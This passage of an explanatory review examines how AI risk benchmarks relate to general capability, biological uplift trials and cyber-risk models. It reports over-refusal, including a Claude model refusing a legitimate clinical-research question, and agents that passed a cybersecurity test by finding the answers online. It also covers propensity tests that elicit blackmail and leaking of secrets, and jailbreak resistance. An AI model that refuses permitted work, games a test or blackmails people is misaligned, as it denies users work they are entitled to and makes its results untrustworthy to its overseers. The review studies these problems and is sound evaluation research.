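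The specific part is hard to measure because it is mixed with the test's random noise. If noise makes up a tenth of the variance in biology scores, it makes up more than half of the 19% that general ability leaves unexplained. Analysts also have to estimate general ability from other benchmarks. If their estimate correlates at 0.9 with true general ability, each test correlates at only 0.81 with the estimate, and the partial correlation between the biology and cyber tests is 0.45 even though their specific parts are unrelated. A partial correlation above zero can therefore come entirely from error in the estimate of general ability.

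### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many safety tests largely measure general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differed most, which explained about 71% of the variation. They then correlated this capability score with the models' scores on safety benchmarks, adjusted so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

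| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
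| WMDP, chemistry | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely tracked model capability. A developer could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

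They consider WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) largely immune to this, because a more capable model looks more dangerous on it. That makes it a sensible warning about capability in general. But a correlation of −0.88 with general capability makes it as hard to tell biological from cyber risk as a correlation of 0.88 would. If the product rule holds approximately for these rank correlations, the biology and cyber scores would correlate at about 0.75 even if they had only general capability in common.

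A test that can't separate risks across models may still help compare two versions of the same model. For example, some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and WMDP can measure whether they succeeded. If the biology score falls while general scores stay the same, the change must be in knowledge specific to biology rather than in general ability. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar check for safety tests, in which researchers alter a model's personality traits and see whether its safety score changes while its general knowledge score stays constant.

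Test designers can sometimes remove in advance the part of a score that reflects general capability. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of it, the Brier score, is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the Brier score but at only 0.20 with the square root of the calibration error.

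They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too. In later work, Desai and colleagues found that their 56 benchmarks often disagreed about the same safety concept. They also examined what made two benchmarks rank models alike. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When they grouped the formats into only two categories, graded by a language model or not, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. Two biosecurity tests might therefore agree because they use the same kind of grader.

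Capability benchmarks for knowledge and for reasoning correlated about as strongly with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind. But Desai and colleagues did not subtract the effect of general ability, which may hide specific differences between the two kinds.

In the data, the benchmarks most clearly distinguished refusal from over-refusal. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, so a model that does well on one test tends to do badly on the other. Researchers designed the over-refusal tests to catch what refusal tests miss, and the same approach might work for dangerous capabilities. A biosecurity test could come with an equally difficult test of harmless biology, so that analysts could look at the difference between the two scores.

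Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, subtracted general ability, as measured by two knowledge tests, when they studied benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). One of these benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After the adjustment, safety on AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, across 19 models. A poor measure of general ability can't easily explain this, because ability was almost unrelated to jailbreak resistance in these models (0.08). So safety tests can measure something beyond general ability that also shows up on other tests. But both tests score compliance with harmful requests, and the uncertainty interval for the 0.72 correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

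With so few models, correlations like these can easily mislead. In an early sample of seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. The correlation was −0.64 in that sample but 0.02 with 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

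### How many abilities the scores contain

If benchmark scores reflected only one ability, no set of benchmarks could tell one risk from another. Two recent studies estimated how many abilities the scores reflect, with mixed results.

Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common, and it correlated with the models' size. Adjusting each score for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of what the tasks share is therefore not due to size alone. When Kearns also allowed for the curved relation between ability and score, the dominant factor split into three that explained 41%, 37% and 14%. His final model had smaller average errors on held-out tasks than the earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

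Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. The data covered 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, but only 96 configurations had scores on all 12. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds beforehand and ran two kinds of test, which gave conflicting results.

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. It keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those that appear by chance in random data of the same size. The second factor had a strength of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so the test found a single general factor. The predictive test estimates each benchmark's scores from those of the other eleven. An average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically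 clear gain.

The predictive test therefore suggests that the scores reflect more than one ability. It doesn't show that economic skill is one of them, because three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the average did. The gain also reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well. The size of the general factor is uncertain too. Allowing for curved scores broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data, but a similar correction raised its share in Zhu's data from 75% to 92%.

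The two tests disagree partly because, with 96 configurations, a specific ability has to be strong to stand out from random data but can be weak and still improve predictions. Zhu suggests that designers of new benchmarks run both tests. A biosecurity benchmark that passed neither would probably add little to a general index. If it passed both, it would measure something distinct, but someone would still have to show that this was related to biological risk.

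### What benchmark designers check

Few benchmark designers report the checks needed to show whether a benchmark can tell one risk from another. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks. Of these, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, a first step towards showing that it measures what its name suggests. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters most for the part of a score that is specific to one risk, which is small enough to be lost in noise. Of the papers that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, so two careful teams could build quite different tests of "harmlessness".

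Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only known risks with predefined triggers, and 68% used single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Most (79%) relied on pass/fail rates, which count a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

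A failure rate also doesn't measure how often the situation arises. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of those requests gives about 11 harmful answers about self-harm and 69 hateful ones per million requests of all kinds, a sixfold difference between risks with similar scores. Yu and colleagues call such scores proxies of proxies, because designers reduce a danger to a set of prompts and then the model's answers to a number.

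### Shortcuts and faulty set-ups

Scores can also differ between subjects for reasons unrelated to skill. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, which examines agents' step-by-step records, describes a case in which agents taking a cybersecurity test found the answers in online blogs. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that these models were better at hacking than their general ability would suggest.

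Refusals can have the opposite effect, because many tests count them as failures. A model that could answer 80% of a set of dangerous biology questions but refuses a quarter of them at random scores 60%. A model that never refuses but knows only 60% of the answers gets the same score. If an attacker finds a way around the first model's refusals, its score rises to 80%. Harmless tests provoke fewer refusals, so the first model would look weak at dangerous biology in particular, even though its refusals lowered the score.

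Some faults affect many tests at once. Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and adding a missing tool often raised scores by over 10%. If the biology and cyber tests both run agents on the same faulty software, their scores will rise and fall together even when the models' skills in the two areas don't. An analyst could mistake this correlation for a shared "dangerous capability".

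The paper's main case is an airline version of τ-Bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. The researchers found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer marked as correct contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. An agent's score was the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. The average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers dropped the faulty tasks. The average agent would therefore have been below a risk threshold of 30% before the correction and above it afterwards.

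A scoring rule can mislead even if every task is sound. R-Judge uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that calls every record unsafe would score

2π / (1 + π) = 0.69

where π, the share of records that really are unsafe, is 0.527. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

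### Whether one general score is enough

Regulators may not need a separate test for each risk. If all dangerous capabilities rise together, a general index could show when each one is nearing a dangerous level, provided someone had worked out that level for each risk. Zhu's result supports this, since a simple average predicted most of the variation in tests it did not include.

The argument holds up fairly well for a coarse filter. Suppose that models' abilities follow a bell curve, that skill in dangerous biology correlates at 0.9 with general ability, and that the top 10% of models by that skill are dangerous. A regulator who flags the top 10% by general ability will catch about 69% of the dangerous models. To catch 95%, the regulator has to flag the top 24%, so more than half of the flagged models will be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to further tests, but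 not if it blocks a release.

The general score is much less useful for comparing the best models with one another. In the example, general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in biology skill across all models, but frontier models differ less in general ability. If the standard deviation of their general ability is a third as large, and their specific skills vary as much as before, the contribution of general ability falls from 0.81 to 0.09, while that of specific skills stays at 0.19. General ability then accounts for only 0.09 / 0.28, or 32%, of the variation in biology skill. The general score can therefore correlate strongly with biology skill across several generations of models and still rank the current frontier models poorly.

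GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trails it on software engineering, so the ranking of top models already depends on which ability is measured. Developers can also make a model's abilities uneven on purpose. Removing hazardous biology from the training data should leave a model with less dangerous knowledge than its general score suggests, and training it specially for virology should leave it with more. A regulator who relied on the general score would give no credit for the removal and apply no extra scrutiny to the virology model.

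The argument for a single score fails more clearly for risks that depend on propensity. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B score almost the same on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (33.3% and 33.2%), but Wang and colleagues found AgentHarm safety scores of 0.81 for Haiku and 0.24 for Mixtral. Part of this gap could reflect skill with tools, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. But similar differences appear on other tests. In a larger group of models, after adjusting for general ability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in how safely models behaved in scenarios meant to elicit blackmail or leaks of secrets, and 57% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

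The log study found a similar case on τ-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed about the same share of tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the airline's rules when customers kept pushing.

A regulator also can't assume that propensity improves or worsens with ability at a known rate. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models behaved worse in the blackmail and leaking scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). Across 40 models the correlation was −0.16, and the uncertainty was too large to say whether the relation had changed. Propensity tests have weaknesses, including evaluation awareness, but a general capability score can't replace them. A low score can show that a model is too weak to do a harmful task, but when a model is able to do the task, the score gives little indication of whether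 it will.

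## Biological risk: comparing test scores with what people can do

The harm a person can cause with an AI model depends on what they can do with its answers. There is no known biological attack in which a model helped, although Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Researchers therefore compare test scores with uplift, meaning how much better people do at biological tasks when they have a model. This tests whether scores predict uplift, but not whether uplift leads to harm.

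### What the knowledge tests measure

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and its biology scores closely follow general capability. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. It tests whether models can help troubleshoot virology methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of how models refuse biological requests.

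*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that each list four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten, so scores are low, and experts average about 22%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

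To infer a risk from a high score, an analyst has to assume that a novice can ask the model the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in these tests, using technical terms. An expert who gets a bad answer can spot it and ask again, but a novice may not know what to ask. The score is therefore a better guide to how much a model could help an expert than to how much it could help a novice.

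Companies could once treat a low score on tests of biological knowledge as evidence against danger, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to replace them. METR notes that models now beat experts on most of these tests. Harder tests have not restored that evidence. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three computer-based tasks that combine biology with software skills, and every agent tested beat the median expert on all three.

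### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers measure uplift by randomly dividing people into groups, called arms, and giving only some of them a model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in talent and background, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defines the uplift ratio as

U = performance with the model / performance without it

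People without the model should still have search engines and any other tools an attacker would use, since withholding them would exaggerate U. The paper also recommends running the model alone on the same tasks. If it does as well alone as people do with its help, they may only be passing on its output. When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, however, the lack of successes could easily be luck. If one person in ten can do the task unaided, a comparison group of ten will contain no successes 35% of the time.

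Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them safe stand-in tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests first checking that results on a stand-in predict results on similar tasks, for example that they explain more than a quarter of the variation. This is a lenient standard, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. Researchers also need to choose the endpoint, the result that counts as success, before they see the data. Otherwise they could pick whichever measure gave the answer they wanted.

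Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on how many people take part and how often they succeed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would worry a regulator, such as a fivefold increase, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. If the result is not statistically significant, researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect beyond a limit they set in advance.

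### From written plans to laboratory work

The first trials asked people to write plans. In January 2024 OpenAI reported on a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some of whom had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Also in 2024, RAND, a research organisation, had 15 teams plan an attack with or without a language model. It found no significant uplift either (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The models also often refused to help, so the study partly tested their safeguards.

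In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, by contrast, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, according to the course page *Dual-Use Risk*. Zhang and colleagues note that uplift studies of this period were extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants, so the ratio is imprecise. It also compares scores for plans, and a high-scoring plan can still contain an error that would make it fail. Anthropic had found such errors in even the best plan from a trial of an earlier model.

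Zhang and colleagues then tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with models and without them. The other 47, who could program, each worked either with models or without them throughout. Access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline result, "4.16 times more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, and accuracy itself rose only about 3.5-fold.

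On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one set of tasks, models gave no advantage (53.4% with them, 58.2% without). The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for those tasks, so the models had less to add. Uplift on the other tasks may therefore have come partly from models helping participants find the right source, which a knowledgeable friend could also do for an attacker.

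In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory study with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked on their own on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them first had four hours of training in using language models, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The judges did not know who had used a model.

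The endpoint was success at three core tasks. Four people with models and five without them achieved it, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

People with models did better on other measures. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were more likely to reach the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit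 is therefore more likely than none, but the trial did not establish that models help.

The newer trials again test planning. In 2026 Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The gain was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of the company's new model in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. The comparison group had Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. This comparison is sensible for estimating how much releasing one more model adds to the danger, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides. Reflection reports that its result was not statistically significant.

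### Whether the scores predicted the results

Benchmark scores correctly suggested that novices would do better on computer-based tasks with models than without them, but were less useful for predicting how well they would do. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5%, and novices with models 25.3%. An analyst who used the models' score to predict the novices' score would have placed the novices well above the experts, but the novices scored lower.

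Expectations based on benchmarks were less accurate in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores, and both they and the forecasters expected success to at least double. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

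A single trial still can't show how uplift changes with benchmark scores. Participants in the laboratory trial switched freely between models, so the trial provides only one data point for the relation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes predicting uplift from several benchmarks with a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a benchmark score and each β is how much uplift changes with it. Estimating even one β requires trials of models with different scores, using the same tasks and similar people. The existing trials differ in almost everything. Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 and the laboratory trial's 0.79, for instance, measure different achievements, so they can't serve as two points on one line.

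### Explaining the gap

The most familiar explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. A model might describe a technique perfectly to someone who still lacks the skill to carry it out. This explanation fits the contrast between large gains on tasks done at a computer and none in the laboratory. It also fits the finding that both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

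Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill, yet more than half of the people without AI models succeeded, which counts against the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that critics conflate basic manual skills, which novices can learn within weeks, with the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years of experience. But their examples of widespread competence, such as biology graduates and student competitions, mostly involve people with teachers. In the trial, where nobody had a teacher, only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

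Some of those failures began with bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right materials and only 12 had completed the task, a success rate of 21%, which suggested that the others had failed at the practical work. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41% (12 of 29).

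Choosing an approach required no manual skill, so better models could remove this obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

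The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although photographs can help when troubleshooting with a model. More practice with models might have helped, although heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

The apparent gap between benchmark and laboratory results could also be due to the trial's low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes than they got. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 people per group.

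Finally, the benchmarks may test the wrong thing. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They usually interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better, so a test of facts would have missed their weakness in choosing the next step. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a similar concern, that tests built from figures in published papers may not capture the ambiguity of everyday results.

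The trial's result may hold for later models for years if manual skill was the main obstacle, but it may already be out of date if the obstacle was wrong advice. The reanalysis makes the second possibility more likely than it seemed when the trial came out, though only a new trial could settle the matter.

### What a null result rules out

The laboratory trial excludes a very large effect. Its confidence interval ends at a 2.62-fold increase in success, so the data are hard to reconcile with the fivefold uplift that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives as an example of a safety concern. They are still compatible with a rise in success from 6.6% to about 17%. Active Site, which ran the trial, says the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

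That conclusion covers novices who had eight weeks and used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also does not cover people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that they may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

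Even a precise measure of uplift would not give the risk of an attack. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents what a fivefold uplift in a future trial would imply, they associated it with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a rare attempt to quantify how uplift affects outbreak risk, but it is not based on outbreak data. Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too limited to support a quantitative threshold.

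### Acting on a capability that tests cannot exclude

Companies had to decide on safeguards before they had the trial's results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons tasks. Anthropic called this a precaution. The model had done well enough in tests that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with a basic scientific education. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several other companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices.

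The case for this rests on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous without safeguards, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and c their cost. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × L > c

If L is 100 times c, a probability just above 1% is enough to justify acting. A company therefore needs only good reason to think that p isn't tiny, not proof of danger. METR adds that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will not have them ready.

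Critics can reply that "cannot rule out" reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's abilities. Once models outscore experts on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer provide reassurance, whether or not anyone has become more dangerous. For example, the laboratory trial included Opus 4 with its filters off and found no significant uplift. But the trial could have missed a doubling, and its results came out nine months after the decision. The results are evidence against the claim that Opus 4 greatly helped novices in the laboratory, but they do not show that the precaution was a mistake at the time.

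Filters strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some scientists. Anthropic explains that attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and that useful medicines can come from toxins, as the blood-pressure drug captopril did from snake venom. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method used in clinical research. All the other models in the comparison answered, including four open-weight ones, and an expert rated two of those answers above the one from Claude Opus 5. This was one question with one grader, but it shows a weakness in the argument from unequal costs. If an attacker can get similar help from an open model, safeguards on a closed one prevent less harm, so L is smaller.

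Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make the opposite criticism of the tests. They argue that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that assessments may give false security if they assume the need for tacit knowledge is a barrier. The laboratory trial is evidence against a strong version of this argument for novices, but the reanalysis supports their doubts about the barrier.

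Anthropic has since made a stronger claim than "cannot rule out" about known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model had "likely crossed" the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic still considered the catastrophic risk very low with its safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the definition of the threshold for novel weapons in August, and the company concluded that its later model, Mythos 5.1, did not reach that threshold.

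MCNAIR objects that this conclusion depends mostly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Even if three randomly chosen experts all found a model of little use, it could still seriously help up to 63% of such experts, at 95% confidence. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger would need much stronger evidence to leave them off.

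## Cyber risk: from benchmark scores to estimated and observed harm

Cybercrime is the best place to test whether a proxy for AI risk tracks real harm, because it happens every day and surveys and police reports record part of its cost. Researchers who study biological risk can run trials, but they have no attacks to compare the results with. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on frontier AI that states explicit risk estimates, and even the most detailed estimates for cyber risk still rely on experts' judgement to turn test scores into losses.

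### From a score to a loss in dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to nine types of cyberattack. It splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, since AI could raise either.

Each of their models starts with a scenario that combines an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to leading states conducting espionage. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past and left out those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios would therefore be weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

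They then estimated a baseline, the harm without useful AI. In one scenario, groups of about ten criminals use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against small and medium-sized companies. Its baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 0.064 is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack. The $0.8 million consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay about $550,000.

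Murray and colleagues could compare this baseline with observed payments. Under the baseline, each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If the roughly 3,000 people they assume to be in this business all worked in groups that earned this much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The totals agree well for such rough inputs, but a model with twice as many attempts and half the chance of success would agree equally well, so the comparison tests only the product of the inputs.

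To account for AI, the researchers needed key risk indicators, measurable quantities that serve as indirect evidence of risk. They considered 24 cyber benchmarks and rejected all but two, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for grading. The two they kept were Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay people to report flaws. The researchers then matched each factor in a risk model to one of these benchmarks, sometimes loosely. For example, neither benchmark tests how well an AI negotiates a ransom, so they used Cybench for that factor because some of its puzzles involve encryption.

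The researchers then used expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario. Typically, they estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step using a model that could solve a given benchmark task and all the easier ones. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then gave final estimates.

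A computer simulation combined the experts' answers. In each of many thousands of runs, it picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplied the values. The results formed a distribution of yearly losses.

Taking all the values from one expert at a time matters because an expert who expects AI to have a large effect on one factor may expect the same for the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the harm per successful attack, while a second thinks it changes nothing. Their estimates of total harm are 16 times the baseline and the baseline itself, which average to 8.5 times the baseline. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5.1 times. The first expert's estimate accounts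 for 94% of the 8.5, so adding or removing a single expert can change the result greatly.

### How much the results depend on judgement

The nine experts thought that AI had already raised the expected harm from ransomware, and that models able to solve harder tasks would raise it further. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with task difficulty.

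Some of the experts were probably poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, so Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

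For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

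With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. These two lower results are partly an artefact, because the baseline ranges had long upper tails, which raise the average, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions without further validation.

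This method relies on expert judgement to link benchmark scores to harm. The researchers acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of the risk factors. The simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the total, but it can't correct an error they all share. If all nine experts overestimate how much a model that solves a puzzle helps a criminal, the result will be too high however many samples the computer draws. Uplift trials could check some of the estimates one step at a time, although this is hardly possible for a scenario such as state espionage.

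*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also combines historical cases with a survey of experts and forecasters. It considers a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most powerful exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Worms, which spread by themselves from computer to computer, would then plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year. Evaluators could test whether a model enables people to develop such exploits before any worm appears, but the damage estimate would be much harder to test.

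### A simulated network as the indicator

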